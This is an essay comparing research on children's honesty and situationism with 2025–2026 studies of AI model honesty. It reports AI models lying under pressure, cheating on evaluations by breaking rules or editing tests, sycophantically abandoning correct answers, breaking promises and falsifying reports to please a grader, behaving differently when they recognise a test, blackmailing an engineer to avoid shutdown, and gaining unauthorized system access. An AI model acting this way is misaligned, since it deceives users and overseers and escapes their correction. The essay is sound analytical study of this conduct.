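Hartshorne and May found that a child's moral knowledge hardly predicted whether she cheated. This could be evidence of fragmentation, but akrasia would produce much the same result. If nearly all children know that cheating is wrong, and they differ mainly in how much they want good marks and how well they control themselves, moral knowledge will barely predict which of them cheat. Broken resolutions and shifts in judgment would also weaken the relation, because the children answered questions about imaginary pupils when they were not tempted themselves.

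Some invented probabilities illustrate how little the finding helps. Suppose researchers had an 80 percent chance of finding such a weak relation if children's honesty is fragmented, and a 70 percent chance if most children who cheat do so from weakness of will. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then become only 53 percent confident in fragmentation.

The finding also suggests, at most, a gap between what children say and what they do, whereas Doris's claim is about differences in how they act from one situation to another. Suppose that half the children in a class cheat on every test and the other half never cheat, and that both halves do equally well on tests of moral knowledge. Knowledge and conduct are unrelated in this class, although every child's behavior is perfectly consistent.

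The tests may not have measured what the children believed. In the first of their articles on moral knowledge, Hartshorne and May allowed that a person's actions might show what he really knows about right and wrong far better than his words do. Hare held a similar view about moral principles. If they were right, some of the children who condemned cheating were only repeating what adults had taught them to say, and their conduct did not conflict with any judgment of their own.

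The weak correlations between honesty tests are more relevant to Doris's claim. They are evidence against the idea that some children are weak-willed in general, since such children would tend to give in on every test. But they are compatible with weakness of will that depends on what each child finds tempting. A boy who badly wants good marks and a girl who badly wants pocket money may both judge all dishonesty wrong, yet give in on different tests.

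Better evidence would come from what children do after cheating. Researchers could give each pupil a private chance to restore her original answers before the teacher saw the paper. Suppose that half of the akratic cheats would take this chance, but only a tenth of those whose honesty is fragmented. If a pupil restored her answers, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give fragmentation a probability of about 17 percent. Hartshorne and May did ask some children afterwards whether they had cheated. But a child might deny it simply because she knew that adults disapproved, whether she was akratic, had broken a resolution, had changed her mind or had no general standard of honesty.

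## How honesty varies with context in AI models

Language models, the AI systems that answer written instructions (prompts) in text, are easier to test than schoolchildren because researchers can repeat the same temptation hundreds of times, and a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure three kinds of conduct that are easy to confuse: lying, cheating on a task, and giving up a correct answer because a user objects.

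*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that different groups of researchers study these with little contact between them. The paper surveys 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) related to deception. All 50 test whether a model states something false. Only nine test whether it leaves out something the user needs to know, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, like the film hero's remark about his pistol. The evidence therefore covers only part of the conduct on Miller's list.

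### Lying

Shi and colleagues count any output as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs, regardless of what caused the output. Miller's formula is stricter, because it depends on what the agent believes the facts are. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is closer to Miller. It asks a model directly to find out what it believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. A model that is sincerely wrong counts as inaccurate but honest.

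Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, lied under pressure. The most capable models tended to be right more than 70 percent of the time when asked directly, but they were not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to be less honest (rank correlation −0.60).

Averaged over all the models, none of the benchmark's several types of situation produced a disproportionate share of the lies. Individual models could still be inconsistent, because the averages would look just as even if half the models lied only in one type of situation and half only in another.

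Some models deceive even when nobody puts pressure on them. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used ordinary questions of increasing difficulty and scored each model on inconsistency in its answers and on signs of strategic intention. In most models, both scores rose as the questions became harder. The exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, whose scores stayed negligible across the range tested. Harder questions also produce more innocent mistakes, so the conclusion depends on how well the second score measures intention.

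### Cheating on tasks

The most direct evidence on cheating comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system while following certain rules. Cheating meant breaking these rules or acting outside the scope of the task. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

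Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. The situation probably matters too. The most persistent cheating that AISI describes occurred on a task that a misconfiguration had made impossible, and the cheating set off a security alert.

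AISI then asked the models about what they had done, much as Hartshorne and May asked some of their pupils. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, so when Constantin writes that most would not admit to having done anything wrong, this does not mean that most denied the act. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules. Under Miller's formula, a model that misunderstood the rules would not have been dishonest, but one that understood them and denied breaking them would have lied as well as cheated.

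Models also judged their own conduct inconsistently. AISI quotes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each calling such an action acceptable on one occasion and unacceptable on another. When a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, it went ahead in some runs and held back in others.

Clearer rules reduce cheating but do not end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first gave no special guidance on cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent under the first set to 8.5 percent under the third, a drop of about three quarters, which is larger than any honesty oath achieved among people in the tax game. Part of the drop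 may have come from telling the models what counted as cheating. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

Kouremetis found much higher rates of cheating than some earlier work did. The US standards agency NIST had audited logs from a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in only 0.3 percent of them. That figure may be low because models seldom cheated or because the auditors' method missed some of the cheating.

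### Giving way to a user

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study of sycophancy at the COP31 climate conference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models got 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style climate questions right. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

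In *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, Das (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first disagreement. Simple disagreement therefore overturned roughly 25 to 28 answers in every 100, while claims of expertise and fabricated evidence overturned only six or seven more.

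A model can reasonably change its answer when a user objects, since the user may know better. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent of the user's. If the user disagrees, the model should switch only if that user is right more than 90 percent of the time. A stranger who only says that the answer is wrong has given no evidence of being that reliable.

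Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause either. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared how often models gave way in six languages on questions they had first answered correctly. Models tended to give way more often in the languages in which they were more accurate, the opposite of what we would expect if they gave way because they were unsure of the facts. For a Llama model, the correlation between accuracy and giving way was 0.82 on one set of questions and 0.83 on another. Each correlation rests on only six points, one per language, so its exact size means little, but the direction was the same across models.

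How often a model gives in also depends on how the researcher challenges it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed 46 percent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Other benchmarks count how many rounds of objection a model withstands, insert a false premise into a mathematical proof, or test whether a model flatters the user's self-image. Each benchmark uses one form of challenge, so none shows how much its results would change if the researchers had objected differently. Allport complained that the results of Hartshorne and May's tests likewise depended on the researchers' choices.

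None of these results proves that the models lied, since their output would be the same either way. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be asserting what it still represents as false, or the objection may have changed its assessment for the rest of the conversation.

### Irrelevant context and moral judgment

Situationists are more interested in influences unrelated to the question, such as the noise of a lawnmower, than in relevant ones, such as a user's objection. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) adapted situationist experiments for AI models. They collected 60 "moral distractors", made up of 30 short texts and 30 pictures, and divided each set equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul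 smell. They placed a distractor before a moral question and measured how much it changed the probability of each answer. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models.

In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the texts shifted the probability of an answer by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. These averages ignore direction. If a text about a picnic made one answer 15 points more likely in half the dilemmas and 15 points less likely in the other half, the average shift would be 15 points, even though the text didn't make the model better or worse overall.

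The direction of the effect is easier to judge in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In these cases, adding unpleasant texts made a small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose the moral option than adding no text. But compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered that probability by at most nine points in any model, so most of the effect on the Llama model must have come from adding any irrelevant text. The unpleasantness itself mattered more on a set of questions about other people's conduct, where a small Gemma model was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones. On longer, more complicated dilemmas from an internet forum, the models' answers no longer shifted in a consistent direction.

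These results are stronger than the dime experiment in one respect, because anyone can repeat them exactly. However, they concern moral judgments, and a model that judges a stranger's behavior inconsistently may still answer factual questions honestly.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, varied the question itself rather than what came before it. They tested three fairly small open models, which anyone can download, on scenarios with conflicts such as truth against consequences. In each scenario, they asked a model to reason as a deontologist, who judges acts by rules, as a utilitarian, who judges them by their outcomes, or as a virtue ethicist. They framed the question in three ways for each outlook. They then translated the answers into formal logic statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked each pair for contradictions.

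The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 percent, depending on the outlook and the scenario. Keeping the outlook fixed was a good precaution, since a model that answers differently as a utilitarian and as a deontologist is only following instructions. But three answers make only three pairs, so each scenario's rate rests on very few comparisons. The framings also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the apparent contradictions may have been reasonable.

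### Questionnaires and conduct

Models look much steadier on questionnaires. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked nine families of models to rank five possible responses to each of seven dilemmas, from most to least ethically preferable. In one dilemma, a colleague has made a mistake in a spreadsheet that managers have already praised, and asks you not to mention it. The responses range from reporting the mistake immediately to leaving the report unchanged. They scored the rankings for truthfulness and four other virtues, and reported an average consistency of 90.3 percent.

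That figure compares repeated runs of the same dilemma. Five responses make ten pairs, and on average two runs put about nine of those pairs in the same order, while random rankings would agree on an average of five. The figure therefore measures temporal stability, and a model that scores 90 percent could still favor openness about the spreadsheet and concealment in the next dilemma. The models were also asked which response is best, not what they would do, and the two often differed among Hartshorne and May's pupils. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos do not claim that their scores show that models have virtues.

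Even questionnaire answers become less steady when the context changes. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard human personality inventory covering five traits to four models and two agent systems, which are programs that organize a model's work on longer tasks. Under neutral conditions, scores barely changed over five trials. The researchers then told the systems to imagine being in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events. Two of the events, divorce and unemployment, produced the largest changes.

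The reaction depended on both the model and the software around it. GPT-4o-mini's score for conscientiousness typically fell by about two points when it imagined being in a different place. AutoGen, an agent system built on GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points in several of these places. It is unclear how much of this is a change in personality, since a model that has just read that it lost its job may only be role-playing. The five traits also omit Honesty–Humility, the trait most relevant to cheating.

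Two studies compare such scores with behavior directly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether models' self-reported traits predict their behavior on five tasks in the ways expected from human psychology. The match varied by trait, task and model. Qwen was the only model family in which all the traits predicted a measure of honesty in the expected direction.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play many different characters, and compared how agreeable each character was with how sycophantic the model became when playing it. Agreeableness predicted sycophancy well in one small model, OLMo 3 7B (correlation 0.85), but not at all in Qwen 3 0.6B (0.01). In Yi 6B Chat, more agreeable characters were slightly less sycophantic (−0.29).

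### Comparing models and rerunning one

No published study seems to have correlated many different tests of honesty across a large group of AI models, as Hartshorne and May did with children. The nearest equivalent is a side analysis in *Lies We Can See* (2026), which compared 12 models' honesty scores on MASK with how often they won as the impostor in a game of hidden identities. If honest models make poor impostors, the correlation should be negative. It was −0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Two models with similar honesty scores, 55 and 58, won 36.5 and 66.7 percent of their games.

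Even a clear result would have been little evidence about consistency, because winning measures skill at deceiving, whereas MASK measures willingness to lie. Players of such a game also expect the impostor to lie, so by Miller's formula the impostor's lies may not be dishonest.

The small number of models is a more general problem. In a correlation across tests, each model counts as one individual, however many times researchers run it. On Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos's questionnaire, Claude scored higher than GPT on truthfulness (86.0 against 81.1), and the Claude models also cheated less in AISI's tests. But comparing two developers can't show whether the tests correlate, because a straight line passes through any two points. The table shows how strong a correlation must be for researchers to distinguish it from zero at the usual 5 percent level.

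| Number of models | Study of that size | Weakest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AISI | 0.88 |
| 12 | *Lies We Can See* | 0.58 |
| 22 | Kouremetis | 0.42 |
| 27 | *The MASK Benchmark* | 0.38 |
| 97 | None of these | 0.20 |

All of these studies are thus too small to detect a correlation of 0.20, the average that Hartshorne and May found. Researchers would need about 194 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and more in practice, because models from one developer share much of their data and training and so are not independent. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* gets a large sample by having one model play many characters, but the result describes the characters that the model can play, not differences between models.

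Researchers can measure how often a model is honest in a given context by running it many times, which gives them a great advantage over those who study children. If AISI's 475 runs were independent, they would be enough to estimate each model's rate of cheating to within about three percentage points. A model with no memory of earlier runs also cannot become bolder after getting away with dishonesty, as a child might. But it may still recognize that it is being tested, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that leading models behave differently when they do.

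Researchers can also separate a stable pattern from noise by running each task several times and reporting the results for each task separately. A model that cheats on 10 percent of its runs may always cheat on the same two tasks out of 20, or may cheat occasionally on all of them, and a single pass through the tasks would not show which.

In Kouremetis's study, 22 models each attempted 23 tasks once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The results can therefore show how much the models differ overall, but not whether a model that cheated on a particular task would do so again. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but some of those increases may have been chance. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra case of cheating raises its rate by more than four percentage points.

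## Whether an AI model's inconsistent honesty is a set of local dispositions

Many tests of AI models' morality assume, as Shaw and colleagues point out, that a model has stable values or traits to measure. A model that tells the truth in one context and deceives in another casts doubt on this assumption, but there are at least four possible explanations for what it does:

- Training in different contexts gave the model separate dispositions, like the local traits that Doris attributes to people.
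- The model always pursues one aim other than honesty, such as a high score, and tells the truth when that serves the aim.
- The model has the same chance of being honest in every context, and any differences are random.
- The model has a general judgment in favor of honesty, but in some contexts something overrides the judgment or the model revises it.

### What repeated runs can exclude

Suppose researchers ask each of two invented models, Heron and Plover, two questions, 100 times per question. The first is from a customer asking whether a product has a known defect, which it does. The second is from a manager asking whether some code passed its tests, which it did not.

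| Honest answers out of 100 | Product defect | Failed tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 98 | 10 | 54 |
| Plover | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The averages are the same, as they were for Clara and her erratic classmate. But if Heron had the same 54 percent chance of being honest in each context, its two totals would differ by 14 or more only about one time in twenty. They differ by 88, so random variation cannot explain the pattern. The other three explanations remain possible.

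Plover's results rule out any explanation that predicts very different conduct in these two contexts, such as an honest disposition for customers and a dishonest one for managers, or an aim or temptation that strongly affects only one of the answers. Random variation is the simplest explanation, but Plover might also have a general judgment that gives way about half the time in either context. Or it might aim to please whoever is asking and guess afresh each time what they want to hear.

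A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users of many models can turn off this randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable word, whereas nobody can turn off a child's passing moods to see how she would act without them. With the randomness off, and if the choice between honesty and lying depended on a single word, Plover would be honest nearly every time in both contexts, while Heron would be honest about every defect and lie about every failed test.

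Further runs of the same two questions would not help to choose among the explanations that remain for Heron. Researchers would have to change something and see whether its 10 honest answers about failed tests increased:

| Explanation | What should make Heron more honest about failed tests |
|---|---|
| Separate dispositions | Training on similar reports about code, but not training on questions about products |
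| One aim, such as a high score | A belief that honest reports about code score better |
| A general judgment that gives way | Removing whatever overrides the judgment, or prompting Heron to reconsider |

Researchers have tried versions of all three on real models.

### Seeking the grader's approval

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way.

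Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, used checkpoints (saved versions) from different stages of the training of OpenAI's o3. This training aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The experiment on honesty had four steps:

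1. The researchers generated a large set of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needs the tool to finish.
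4. They ran each copy about 300 times and counted the broken promises.

The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize this as a test. They also gave leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. Otherwise, a model disposed to please its developers might have treated the grader's preference as theirs.

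| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

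A single aim, doing what the grader rewards, would explain why the late checkpoint keeps its word in some settings and breaks it in others, and would predict what it would do in a new one. An observer who didn't know what the checkpoint believed about the grader might instead attribute a separate local trait to it for each setting. The aim unifies conduct that is fragmented when classified by honesty, just as Ellen's wish to make a good impression unifies hers.

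In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint considered in its written reasoning whether to admit that it could not finish the task. It concluded that the grader would mark this as a failure, and then planned to make the promise and break it, a plan it called "explicit deception". This is unlike akrasia, because the model did what it had concluded it should do.

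Explaining a model's behavior by its beliefs about the grader would be worthless if one could always invent a belief to fit the behavior. Explaining a pupil's conduct by how she interpreted a test carries the same risk. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the beliefs in advance.

They also looked for the same aim in matters unrelated to honesty, using points of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the preferences of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the requirements of an invented European law, against one another. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint favored the grader's preferences more strongly than the early one did, while its choices among the other three changed much less.

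Another experiment tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. When the grader's preference changed, this version's choice between two ways of building a list shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The documents did not mention cheating, so learning to cheat seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences. The effect was much smaller in a second model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

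The evidence for a single aim has limits. The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. Training on the extra documents also produces a new model, and may change more than its beliefs about the grader. For example, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps because the documents discussed honesty so much.

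Højmark and colleagues do not regard reward-seeking as a global trait either. A model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat and think about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. Grader-seeking could then explain everything Heron does with code, while something else could explain how it treats customers. Heron's conduct would then be more unified than a list of its honest and dishonest acts suggests, but its grader-seeking would still be a local disposition.

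### How far training in one context carries over

If a model's honesty consists of separate dispositions, training it to behave well in one context should have little effect in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough for earlier models that people used mainly for chat. But when Claude 4 models acted on their own with software tools in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Hartshorne and May's theory of common elements would have predicted a similar failure.

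The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and then tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas much like the tests | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| A larger set of the answers with ethical reasoning | 1% |
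| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 1% or less |

The advice training worked as well as the best training on dilemmas like the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's behavior in broader audits. Training on near-copies of the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not in separate audits, so it seems to have produced something like a local trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

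The advice training carried over through similarity of meaning, one of Burton's two gradients, since a user faced the dilemma in training and the AI faced it in the tests. But the topic alone was not enough, as the misbehavior rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Physical similarity also mattered. In another experiment, a model improved faster on the dilemmas when its chat-based training included descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions, even though it never needed the tools.

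These tests cover blackmail and sabotage as well as deception, so the rates don't measure dishonesty alone. Other evidence also suggests that training can have narrow effects. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans on repairing models that had learned bad behavior. After further training on good examples, the models appeared almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the bad behavior often returned when a prompt resembled the training that had taught it. The repair had apparently added a good disposition for most contexts without removing the bad one.

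Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, found that training on one kind of request can also change how a model responds to many others. They started with a small model that was trained only to be helpful and responded unsafely to more than 90 percent of a standard set of harmful requests. They then trained versions of it on 1,000 examples each. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were good responses to a single kind of request, for help with either harassment or illegal acts. Every version also became safer on kinds of request that its training had left out. Even in the version that improved least, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points.

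Another AI model had revised the training answers to fit one of four ethical outlooks, such as consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. The versions were trained on only one kind of harmful request, but they tended to agree with general statements typical of the outlook behind their answers. The effect was weakest for the outlook that the model should be subordinate to humans. Del Pinal and colleagues take this as support for the persona selection model, a theory that a language model first learns to imitate many characters from text, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. Narrow training can then have broad effects because it selects a whole character.

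The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The small model had no earlier safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve, and it was trained and tested only on text requests. Claude had to apply lessons from conversation when acting with tools, which may be harder than applying them to a new topic. Agreeing with a statement about ethics is also easier than acting on it, as Hartshorne and May's pupils showed.

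How far a model generalizes from its training also depends on what it learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training if they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. So researchers can't tell from the training examples alone whether a model will learn a local disposition or a general one. To find out for Heron, they would have to train it on honest answers about products and see whether it became more honest about failed tests.

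### Honesty that something overrides

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has the correct answer available. In a preliminary study in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the change to a single internal feature, a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature restored accuracy to 93 percent.

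This is good evidence of an override, because the model's ability to answer remained intact and one identifiable process interfered with it. It is weaker evidence of deliberate deception, because the model scored 48 percent, which is about what guessing would produce, while a model that always chose the false answer would score close to zero. The study shows only that the model normally gives correct answers and that a tendency to refuse can prevent this, not that the model had a judgment in favor of honesty.

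*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models become more honest when they have time to reason. In one dilemma, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers asked several models, most of them fairly small, to choose the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning.

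The models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately, but less often when honesty required giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with research in which people tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate.

There are two ways to explain the improvement. The models may already have judged in favor of honesty, though their immediate answers sometimes failed to reflect that judgment. Or they may have had no settled judgment and formed one while reasoning.

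If the models had formed their judgments while reasoning, their conclusions should be predictable from that reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning behind an equal number of honest and deceptive recommendations, with the conclusions removed. It correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest recommendations but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones. Nearly half of the deceptive recommendations therefore followed reasoning that seemed to favor honesty. Some of these could be the closest thing in a language model to akrasia. But the reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, so the second model may have defaulted to "honest" when neither side was clearly favored.

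Yuan and colleagues also tried rewording the dilemmas, rerunning them, and adding random noise to the models' internal activity. All three reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. They conclude that honesty is a stable default, and that reasoning helps because it gives a model more opportunity to return to it.

Random variation could produce part of this result. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of being honest each time it answers, whatever it said before. If it answers again, it will reverse 80 percent of its deceptive answers but only 20 percent of its honest ones, even though neither kind of answer is more stable. Stronger evidence that deceptive answers are less stable comes from stopping a model after each sentence of its reasoning and asking for its answer. The model kept to a deceptive answer for fewer sentences in a row than to an honest one, even when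 it finally chose to deceive.

So the study gives some evidence that the models leaned toward honesty before reasoning, but it does not show that they had already judged honesty to be best. A model that had made this judgment should apply it to cases for a reason, yet the dilemmas in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer into an honest one differed greatly between models. This suggests that where reasoning helped depended on accidents of training. If a model has no earlier judgment to violate or revise, its hasty deceptive answer is neither akratic nor the result of a judgment shift. The models were also recommending what someone else should do, and they might behave differently when reporting their own work.

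To test whether a prior judgment exists, researchers could change a model's view of deception in one subject and see whether its conduct changes in another.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a standard it started with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names "motivated reasoning" as one cause of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Such cases could be judgment shifts, like Clara's decision that she nearly knew three of the words. They may become harder to detect because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

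### Where the comparison with people fails

Clara grades one test at a time and remembers what she did last week. But thousands of copies of a model can answer questions at the same moment, some honestly and some not, normally without knowing what the others said. Heron, with 10 honest answers out of 100, could be one agent that is honest a tenth of the time, or 100 short-lived agents of which ten are honest.

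Concepts that involve memory are especially hard to apply to such copies. A person can break a resolution she made the day before, but a new copy of Heron can break only one it made in the same conversation or one it was given a record of. If a copy expresses regret for a lie, that does not make the next copy more honest. Temporal stability also means less in a model. Someone who stays honest for years has done so through changes in her mood, company and fortunes, whereas Heron may give the same answers next month only because nobody has altered it.

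A model can also speak as different characters. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about Claude's constitution, models gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The researchers found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

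People play roles too, and under Miller's formula, an actor is not dishonest if the audience knows it is watching a play. But a model may take on a character without the user's knowledge. If it then tells the user that a faulty product is sound, the user is deceived as much as if the model had spoken as itself.

According to Qureshi, Evans currently guesses that most of what looks like sophisticated agency in a model belongs to such characters rather than to a hidden agent behind them. He adds that a drive to maximize training rewards may not be fully part of the assistant character that users normally talk to. If he is right, the assistant could have a sincere and general standard of honesty while the model as a whole sometimes did whatever the grader rewarded. In that case, no single label, such as "fragmented" or "akratic", would fit both the character and the model.

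It is therefore unclear what the agent is. It could be the trained model, one of its characters, a single conversation, or the model together with the software that runs it. In Yu and colleagues' study, that software greatly affected the personality scores. Suppose Heron answers customers as a conscientious shop assistant and managers as a contractor who will say anything to get paid. If the agent is the model, its honesty differs sharply between contexts and may be fragmented. If each character is an agent, one is almost always honest and the other seldom is, but neither is inconsistent. If each conversation is an agent, there are 200 agents with one opportunity each to be honest or dishonest, so the question of consistency across situations does not arise.

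A manager who only wants to know whether to trust Heron's report on the tests does not have to choose among these answers, because nine out of ten such reports are false whichever answer is correct.
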